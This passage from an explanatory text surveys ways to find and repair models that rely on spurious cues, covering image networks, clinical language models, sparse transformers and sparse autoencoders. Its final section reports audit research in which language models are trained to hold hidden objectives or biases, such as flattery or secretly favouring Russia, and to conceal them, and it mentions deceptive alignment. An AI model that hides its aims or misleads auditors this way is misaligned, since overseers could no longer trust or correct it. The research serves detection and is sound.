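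- The second term penalises wrong reasons. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if an expert has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how much the log probabilities would change if that pixel changed slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases equally costly.
- The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small, a standard precaution against memorising the training data.

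The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

Suppose a yes-or-no scanner model gives the mark a weight of 3 on the log-odds scale and correctly rates a patient as 90% likely to be ill. The prediction error is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. The gradient for the mark is $3\times(1-2\times0.9)=-2.4$, and its square is 5.76. With $\lambda_1=0.02$, the penalty is about 0.12, close to the prediction error. If the model reached the same 90% with a weight of 0.5 on the mark and more weight on the tissue, the error would stay the same and the penalty would drop to 0.003. When two models fit the data equally well, the penalty therefore steers training toward the one that relies less on the mark.

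Developers can't choose $\lambda_1$ by its score on validation data, as they normally would with such a setting, because a penalty of zero will score best if that data contains the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal, and they found that a value ten times too high or too low made little difference.

Researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same design on ordinary digits. Penalising the network for relying on the patches brought its score back to the ordinary level. This is close to an ideal case, since the researchers knew exactly which pixels to mark and the digits were still easy to read.

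Schramowski and colleagues moved the penalty on gradients from the pixels to the network's last convolutional layer, because Grad-CAM, the method they used to make heatmaps, computes them from that layer.

### The leaf networks after repair

For the hyperspectral images, the researchers had no test set without the agar cue, so they made two. In one, they replaced the background of every test image with the average colour of the backgrounds in the training data. In the other, they used the average colour of the whole training images, including the leaf.

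| Test images | Original network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Colour, unchanged | 89% | 87% |

The repaired network scored 4 points lower than the original on the ordinary test, but 6 and 32 points higher on the altered ones. Its heatmaps also marked the leaf spots, which the original network had barely used. Together, these results are good evidence that the network now relies more on the leaf.

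The repaired network still relied partly on the background. A network that ignored it would have scored 95% on all three hyperspectral tests, but the repaired one lost 8 and 13 points when the background changed. The altered images show the same leaves under the same lamps, so this contrastive test does not measure how the network would perform on plants in a field.

The researchers tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the colour network ignore the background in every training run. They suggest that colour images contain less useful information about the leaf, because the repaired hyperspectral network relied mainly on light outside the three colour bands. A penalty can stop a network from using a wrong pattern only if the data also contain a valid pattern it can learn.

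Schramowski and colleagues also trained a network on five classes of the PASCAL photographs, including the horses with the source tag. The penalty removed the tag from the heatmaps, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The researchers report no test on photographs without tags, so their results do not show whether the repair helped. The clean heatmaps are weak evidence that the network stopped using the tag, because training penalised the gradients used to make them. Other researchers have shown that a network can be altered to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions, and Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that such penalties are not guaranteed to work in general. Developers can find out whether the network still uses the tag by erasing it from some test photographs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

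Developers can also use the training data to teach a model to ignore irrelevant regions of an image. After an expert marks such a region, a program makes copies of the image with the same label but random values in that region. In a test with clothing images that had a misleading patch, one copy per image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. Unlike the penalty, this approach works for any kind of model. But the "expert" in this test was a program that marked every patch correctly, which real experts may not do.

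### Projecting out a direction

Some cues, such as a colour cast or a mannequin, have no fixed region for an expert to mark. Anders and colleagues remove them from the network's activations instead. They first find the cue's concept activation vector $v$, the direction that TCAV uses to represent a concept in one layer. If $x$ is a picture's activations, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the cue, the program replaces $x$ with

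$$h(x)=x-(v\cdot x)\,v+(v\cdot z)\,v.$$

Every picture's position along $v$ then equals the average for clean pictures. For example, if $v=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $x=(5, 5)$, the position is $v\cdot x=7$. If clean pictures average 2, the program subtracts $5v$ and the activations become $(2, 1)$. The network needs no further training, but its weights have not adapted, so the researchers call this suppressing the cue rather than unlearning it.

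They tried the method on a network trained on ImageNet, where photographs of stoles often show them on mannequins. They scaled each picture's outputs so that the largest was 1. When they added the mannequin direction to the activations of pictures from 100 classes, the average output for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the output for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Projection returned the output for the correct class to 0.87 and the output for "stole" to 0.11. It hardly changed the outputs on unaltered pictures.

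We can learn little about mannequins from this test, because it uses the same direction to create the problem and to remove it. A related experiment shows that such a test can mislead. The researchers added cue directions to the activations of other classes and trained the network further, so that each cue would stop predicting one class. This worked for all four of the cues they examined closely, according to the accuracy test. But for one of them, a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas, the heatmaps showed that the network still used part of the pattern. The direction had probably failed to capture all of it.

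Their experiment with coloured digits is more convincing, because they coloured the test images themselves. Each network was trained on data in which a fifth of the examples of one digit were coloured. When they coloured every test image, the accuracy of some networks fell to about 10%. Projection improved accuracy on coloured images, though the results varied widely between digits. Colouring a fifth of the examples of every digit and training further worked better, and all the networks then reached around 99% on both coloured and ordinary images.

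Projection can also damage useful features that do not lie at right angles to $v$. In the example above, the first unit's activation fell from 5 to 2. If that unit also helped to recognise the object, the network has lost part of that information. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes to limit the damage by applying the projection only under certain conditions, such as when an explanation shows that the cue was relevant to the prediction. The network then processes the other pictures without the projection.

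### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that networks that rely on a wrong pattern have often learned the right one as well. Their main example is Waterbirds, an artificial set of pictures in which 95% of waterbirds and landbirds appear on the matching background. A network trained on it got 73.8% right in its worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately, such as landbirds on water. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

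Their repair therefore keeps the rest of the network:

1. Train the network in the usual way and discard its last layer.
2. From held-out data, take every picture in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the other groups. Background and bird type are now unrelated.
3. Train a new last layer on these pictures, which amounts to a logistic regression on the network's features. Repeat with ten random selections and average the weights.

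The table compares this with Group DRO, an established method that gives extra weight during training to whichever group has the highest error. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training pictures show blond men.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
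| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they correspond to the same-source score. On CelebA, that score fell by four points, or 40 more errors per 1,000 portraits. If blond men were the worst group, about ten of the 1,000 portraits would show them, and the repair would correct about four of those ten. The repair is a poor choice if the model will be used on the same mix of people after release. It makes sense if the mix will change, or if the developers can't accept a model that misclassifies half of a group.

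The method also requires the model to have learned useful features that are separable from the spurious ones. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious patterns. One possible reason is that a new last layer can only reweight existing features. If a single feature responds to both a disease and a hospital's marker, changing its weight changes the influence of both.

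### Masking words in discharge notes

Developers can also remove the cue from the data and retrain the model. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, with a language model that uses hospital notes to predict whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. Their data covered 1,956 operations at one medical centre, and 438 of the patients went home the next day. The researchers had already excluded notes written too late, but the remaining ones contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". A model that relies on such phrases mostly repeats a plan the doctors have already made.

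They trained a first model and used Shapley values to measure how much each word contributed to its predictions. They masked a word in the training notes if its average contribution was among the largest and it appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "home" and "tomorrow". They then trained a second model with the same design and settings on the masked notes.

| Score on unmasked test notes | First model | Second model |
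|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Precision (share of predicted discharges that were correct) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall (share of actual discharges that the model predicted) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

Among 1,000 similar patients, about 224 would go home the next day. The second model would identify about 24 fewer of them than the first, and would wrongly predict discharge for about 32 fewer of the patients who would stay.

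The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If a patient stays, a 90% forecast of going home scores 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. A model's Brier score is better when it ranks patients correctly and when it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of patients with a 60% forecast go home. The second model ranked patients slightly worse, so its better Brier score probably came from calibration.

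Cho and colleagues see the lower AUC as a trade-off for a more valid model. They may be right, but their test can't confirm it. The test notes still contained the suspect words, so the study didn't measure performance on notes where those words are missing or misleading. The researchers acknowledge that they also didn't compare the model with one trained after masking random words. Masking any words might have made the predictions more cautious. A model may also infer a masked word from the words around it. In the researchers' example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only the word "tomorrow".

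The prepared list also weakens the case for the explanation. Attributions narrowed the list but could not add words to it, so the method could not find a cue that nobody had suspected. A team could have masked the whole list without training a first model. Better data might have made the masking unnecessary, since a boosted-tree model that used only coded records, such as procedures and demographics, had an AUC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042.

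### Repairs with and without explanations

Training a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA without any heatmap or concept direction. However, someone had to know that the background or the person's gender was the problem and label pictures accordingly. An explanation is one way to learn this, and often the only way when nobody suspects the cue. The results so far do not show that developers who already know the problem need explanations to repair the model.

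The strongest evidence for explanation-based repair comes from settings where data are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared three such repairs with last-layer retraining and Group DRO on small image sets in which the cue almost always matched the class in both the training and validation data. The explanation-based repairs generally did better. They were the projection method, a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the cue's direction, and counterfactual knowledge distillation, which was the most consistent. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes this last method in detail. It alters pictures until the current model changes its answer and uses the results as new training examples. For instance, if erasing a source tag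 changes the answer from "horse" to "no horse", the altered picture still shows a horse and can go back into the training data with that label.

The comparison favours this result because Bender helped to develop counterfactual knowledge distillation, and because the study applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the cue, whereas developers usually apply it from the start of training. Still, the disadvantage of last-layer retraining in this setting is easy to understand, because the balanced set has only twelve pictures if the smallest of four groups has three.

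Scarce data also make it hard to choose between repairs. With three pictures in the smallest group, one changed answer moves that group's accuracy by 33 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that this made model selection and tuning unreliable. They also tried to replace human group labels with groups found by SpRAy, the program that sorts heatmaps, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or the smallest groups were very small.

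Developers can also use explanations to repair a model without first identifying the wrong cue. Ross and colleagues trained a network on the digits with grey patches, marked the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained a second network that had to rely on other pixels. The second network matched the accuracy achieved on ordinary digits. With real data, an expert would still have to decide which network relied on better features.

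One method in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* leaves the faulty model unchanged and combines its predictions over edited versions of each new text. This method sometimes did better than a model trained on balanced data without the shortcut.

### Several cues at once

When a model relies on several cues, as the COVID-19 detectors seem to have done, removing the effect of one can make the model worse for some patients. Suppose that signs of disease in the lungs add 1 to the log-odds of disease, a marker adds or subtracts 2, and shoulder position adds or subtracts 1.5. An ill patient whose marker lowers the log-odds and whose shoulder position raises them gets a total of $1-2+1.5=0.5$, so the detector correctly predicts disease. If the developers remove only the effect of shoulder position, the total becomes $-1$ and the detector misses the disease.

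Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this effect in a simplified linear model. In that model, repairing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in individual groups until enough cues are repaired. Experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern. Alavi's method trains on edited pictures, such as birds with new backgrounds. On the Waterbirds and UrbanCars benchmarks, it beat methods that use group labels, but it selected its edits from a library that already contained the right ones.

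In the X-ray example, the detector is least accurate for ill patients whose marker and shoulders both point to "healthy". The repair raises their total from $-2.5$ to $-1$, but the detector still misses them, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero. Worst-group accuracy would not show that the detector now also misses patients it used to diagnose correctly. Developers would have to measure accuracy separately for every combination of cues to notice this.

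## Sparse transformers: what an easily traced model costs in capability

Most of these repairs depended on someone first finding the wrong pattern, which would be easier if people could read the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models that OpenAI trained so that a person could follow their internal connections. On a few simple tasks, the researchers could trace how a model reached its answer, and they used one of these explanations to correctly predict when the model would fail. But such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

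### Why a transformer's neurons are hard to read

A transformer, the usual design for language models, splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each place in the list is called a channel. The transformer updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, while neurons combine the numbers in a single token's list and add the result back to it. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

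It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons. (Here a feature is a property that the network has learned to represent, such as "this token opens a quotation", and not a column in a table.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used very small networks to find out whether this is possible. The networks squeeze a list of features $f$ into a shorter list $h$ and then try to recover it:

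$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose three features share two dimensions. At most two directions can be at right angles, so the features use directions 120° apart, $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, with $b = 0$. If only the first feature is present, $h = (1, 0)$. Reading $h$ back along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns this into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the result is 0, 0 and 0.

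When each of the three features is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together half the time. When each is present in 1% of inputs, this happens about three times in 10,000. Overlap therefore causes little interference when features are rare, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that the toy networks pack features into shared dimensions as the features become rarer. But overlap makes the network harder to read. The first number in $h$ is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for either of the others, so it has no single meaning.

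The toy networks show that superposition can work, but not that it is the main reason neurons in large models are unreadable. Gao and colleagues call it a hypothesised cause.

### Training with most weights at zero

Seet and colleagues argue that superposition will remain an obstacle unless developers deal with it in the network's architecture. Gao and colleagues tried to do so by limiting how many connections each neuron can have. In an ordinary (dense) transformer with 2,048 channels, each neuron reads from and writes to every channel, so it has 4,096 weights. In the sparsest of the new models, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero, which would leave such a neuron with about four nonzero weights.

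The researchers trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started each model dense and reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. One is to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the job. A circuit consists of nodes, such as individual neurons and the points where they read from or write to a channel, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between those nodes. The search for a circuit is called pruning:

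1. The program gives every node a switch. A node that is on works normally. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training data.
2. It adjusts the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a charge for each node that is still on.
3. It keeps the smallest circuit it can find with an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

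Mean-ablation replaces a node's output with its average. Suppose a tenth of tokens are quotation marks, and a neuron outputs 2 on those and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.2. Fixing its output at 0.2 removes the information about where the quotation marks are but leaves its average output to later layers unchanged.

A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with every other node ablated. The researchers also tried ablating only the circuit, and performance fell severely, so the circuits were necessary too.

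### Circuit size and capability

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. At any given level of task error, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers counted edges. Their program removes only nodes, so if ten neurons that read from ten channels remain in a dense model, all 100 weights between them count as edges, even those too small to matter. A program that also removed unimportant edges might find smaller circuits in dense models, and the researchers say pruning edges directly would be better.

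In models with the same total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions of Python code worse. The trade-off was clear in these models, but it is disputed whether developers of tabular models face a similar one.

When the number of nonzero weights was held constant, wider models, which have more weights in total, had smaller circuits and made better predictions. Developers with the resources for a larger model can therefore gain interpretability without losing capability. Longer training also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

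### The circuit for closing a quotation

The circuit for choosing the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps, the second of which uses an attention head. For each token, a head computes a key and a value, and for the current token it also computes a query. If $q$ is the query and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, the head's output is

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{qk_j}}{\sum_i e^{qk_i}}.$$

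This is a weighted average of the values, in which tokens with a high key count most when the query is positive.

In the first step, two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In the second step, a head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as the key and the second's as the value. Suppose the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 6, and the ten other tokens have keys of 0. The mark then receives $e^6/(e^6+10)$, or about 98%, of the weight. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98, and the model closes the quotation accordingly. (These numbers are illustrative.)

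This is a complete account of how the model does the task, and a person can check every step. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a post about the research, adds that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Even in this circuit, some nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

### A failure predicted from the circuit

Another task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested. The circuit first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over the text so far. Its query is almost zero, so it gives every token the same weight. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

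Gao and colleagues realised that the model could miscount opening brackets because it averages them over the number of tokens. Suppose it closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.07 and with one when it is below. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens averages 0.10, and a flat list with one averages 0.05, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens also averages 0.05, so the model would wrongly close it with one bracket. The full model made this mistake when the researchers tested longer lists. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

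Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This does not prove that they contain the same circuit, since other methods based on averaging would fail in the same way. But developers may not need the circuits to match for validation. Studying the sparse model led to a test that exposed a fault in the dense models, which a held-out test with lists of ordinary length could have missed.

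### Limits of the sparse models

The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to wider use. Graphics processors are built to multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights do not form. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on regular blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think that better software would help but that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

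Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from the task. A developer would therefore have to choose a behaviour to examine first, much as TCAV requires a named concept, and could miss a pattern that nobody suspects.

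Circuit size is also only a proxy for understanding, because a circuit with few edges may contain neurons that nobody can interpret. Nor is mean-ablation the strictest test of whether a circuit is faithful. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's output with its output on other, randomly chosen inputs, and the circuit must keep working despite this variation, which mean-ablation removes. Gao and colleagues found this much harder to achieve, and say that their circuits do not fully pass. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* raises a related concern about method. For this 2026 paper, researchers trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in mathematical proofs, using five levels of sparsity to measure how sparsity itself affects claims about circuits.

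### From sparse models to existing ones

Since developers will keep releasing dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with bridges, which translate the activations at each stage of one model into those of the other. Training rewarded the sparse model when a computation could start in one model, switch to the other partway through, and still give the dense model's answer.

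Researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model. When they changed the channel for quotation mark type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are promising but preliminary, as they come from two tasks and a dense model with four layers.

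A sparse model that gives the same answers as the original may still work differently. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method for making an existing model's attention sparse through further training. On two tasks, only about 40–50% of the most important attention heads in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, were also among the most important in its sparse version. The paper describes this as an expected result of simplifying the model, but it makes the sparse version an unreliable surrogate for a developer who plans to release the original.

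In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$, instead of training a second model. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so developers can ablate it and see what changes. Constructing this replacement took less than 1% of the data needed for others that were equally close to the original model, and its circuits needed fewer edges to reach the same performance.

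They tested the method on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 27 billion weights, but replaced only one matrix in it. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices only in the smallest version of GPT-2, and then had to adjust the nonzero weights. The tasks were again simple, such as choosing the right pronoun.

### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) starts from single weights rather than tasks, which could in principle reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. The paper's program sets one weight to zero, finds the places in a text where the predictions change most, and asks a language model to write rules describing those places, such as "a number in quotation marks".

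To test a rule, the program removes the weight, then restores it only where the rule applies. For example, if removing the weight raises the model's error by 0.0010, and restoring it under the rule cuts that increase to 0.0002, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. The program then repeats the test, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover very little. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half of the text.

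| Model | Weights passing on the text used to write the rules | Weights passing reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they have the same architecture, and it supports the claim that sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe. The table also shows how easily an explanation can fit only the examples used to write it. For Pythia, almost all the apparent successes disappeared on new text. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Each rule also covers only when a weight matters, so it explains less than the quotation circuit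 does.

### Are larger networks harder to interpret?

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more room to keep features apart. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine image networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. They showed people pictures that strongly or weakly activated a unit, and asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

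With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved this result, and it did not depend on how accurately the network classified images. With pictures generated to activate the unit, people did somewhat worse on the more accurate networks. The study therefore found no benefit from scale, and only the generated pictures suggested that more accurate networks are harder to interpret.

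The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures were the ones that activated the unit most and least out of a large collection. When the researchers used slightly less extreme pictures with two of the networks, scores dropped sharply, and with generated examples scores fell almost to chance. The study examined only single units, so it would not detect an improvement in features spread over several units.

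The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe what activates each neuron and scored the descriptions. According to a summary in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the scores fell steeply as the studied model got larger. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports that gradient-based explanations also tended to work worse in larger models, although asking the model itself worked better.

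*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports a trend in the other direction: larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons on average, though not every feature followed this pattern. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 features from a few neurons at a time, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The opposing trends are compatible, because a feature may be concentrated in fewer neurons while those neurons also respond to other things, which would make each neuron hard to describe.

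A larger model has more parts to read, even if each part is no harder to read. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, their smallest network, would cost about $25,000. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

Training a model to be interpretable may change this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes models from the company Guide Labs that convert their internal activations into scores for named concepts before predicting the next token. The researchers labelled training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Across a wide range of computing budgets, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale, while the company's measures of interpretability improved.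 Its model with 8 billion weights came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

This approach sacrifices far less than a sparse transformer does, but it also explains less. Developers can see how much each concept contributed to a prediction, except for the part that passes through a channel with no named concepts. The layers that detect the concepts are still those of a dense transformer. If a misleading word caused the model to detect the wrong concept, developers would see that concept but need another method to trace the cause.

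## Language models audited before release

Few language models have named concepts built in, as Guide Labs' models do, so developers usually have to examine an opaque model before release. A benchmark measures how well the model answers a fixed set of questions, but people will use a general-purpose model for many tasks that no benchmark covers. The model can score well on the benchmark and still follow an unwanted pattern in those other tasks.

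Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or a low dose if the patient was Asian. The copies trained with DPO, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, took on the bias but lost little of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions. A developer who checked only that accuracy would probably miss the bias.

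A complete global explanation would reveal any hidden patterns in a large language model's behaviour, but nobody has one. Large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in the sparse transformers that OpenAI trained to be traceable. Auditors therefore look for partial explanations of particular patterns, such as a hidden preference or a habit of flattering users. Barez and colleagues argue that auditors need evidence from inside the model because behavioural tests do not reliably detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing a different aim.

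### Sparse autoencoders

A model's neurons are hard to read partly because it may store more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these features again. It takes the activations $h$ that one layer computes for a token and rewrites them as a longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero:

$$z = \mathrm{Top}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz.$$

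$W$ and $b$ are adjustable numbers, and $\mathrm{Top}$ keeps only the largest results. Each entry $z_j$ is the strength of one feature. The matrix $D$ turns the features back into an approximation of the original activations, and its column $d_j$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

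where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The loss is the share of the variation that the approximation misses. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a program that always outputs the average.

Wu and Che (2026) use this loss in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. Another version keeps $z$ sparse by adding a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$, instead of setting the smaller values to zero. Wu and Che avoid the penalty because it can make a feature look specific to one model when it is not.

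Suppose the autoencoder has learned the directions of the three features that shared two dimensions in the previous section, $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. For a token with only the first feature, $h = (1, 0)$ and the results before the cut are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. For a token with the first two features, $h = (0.5, 0.87)$ and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If the program keeps the three largest results across both tokens, it keeps the 1 from the first and both 0.5s from the second. These are the right features for both tokens, but the second token is reconstructed at only half strength. If the average activation is zero, the loss for that token is 0.25.

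Real autoencoders also miss part of the activations. Wu and Che trained one library of 65,536 features on a single layer from each of four models, and a second library on another four. The loss for these models was between 0.31 and 0.53. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 27 working weeks to read one library, and would learn nothing about the variation it missed or the other layers.

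### Labelling a feature and testing it

The features come without names. To label a feature, a program collects the passages in which that feature is most active and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. The program then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, and scores the description by how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity. Bills and colleagues used the same procedure to describe neurons.

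Wu and Che treat these labels as hypotheses. One reason for caution is absorption, which *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists among the common pitfalls. A feature labelled "desserts" might be inactive in passages about mousse because a separate mousse feature is active instead. Auditors who look only at passages where the feature is active will miss this, so they also have to collect passages about desserts and count how often the feature is active in them.

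A stronger test is to change the feature while the model is running. The auditor can remove it or strengthen it:

$$h' = h - z_j d_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + \gamma d_j.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much the auditor strengthens the feature. Removing the feature is similar to the projection that Anders and colleagues used to suppress a cue in an image network. If the feature makes the model promote a brand, removing it should stop the promotion and leave answers on other subjects unchanged. That result would be the same kind of evidence that Lapuschkin and colleagues got by erasing the source tag from a horse photograph.

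### Audits with a known answer

As with image models, researchers plant faults in language models to test whether auditors can detect them. In the best-known experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), teams of people investigated a model without being told its hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal the objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

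Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in that experiment, so its result does not show how much they contributed. Repeating the experiment with different tools would require new people each time, because the previous team would already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of people as the auditor. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests or being sceptical of AI regulation. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. They counted an audit as successful if any of the ten was right, and ran 16 audits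 per model for each tool.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, without a chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the agent chooses | 51.6% |
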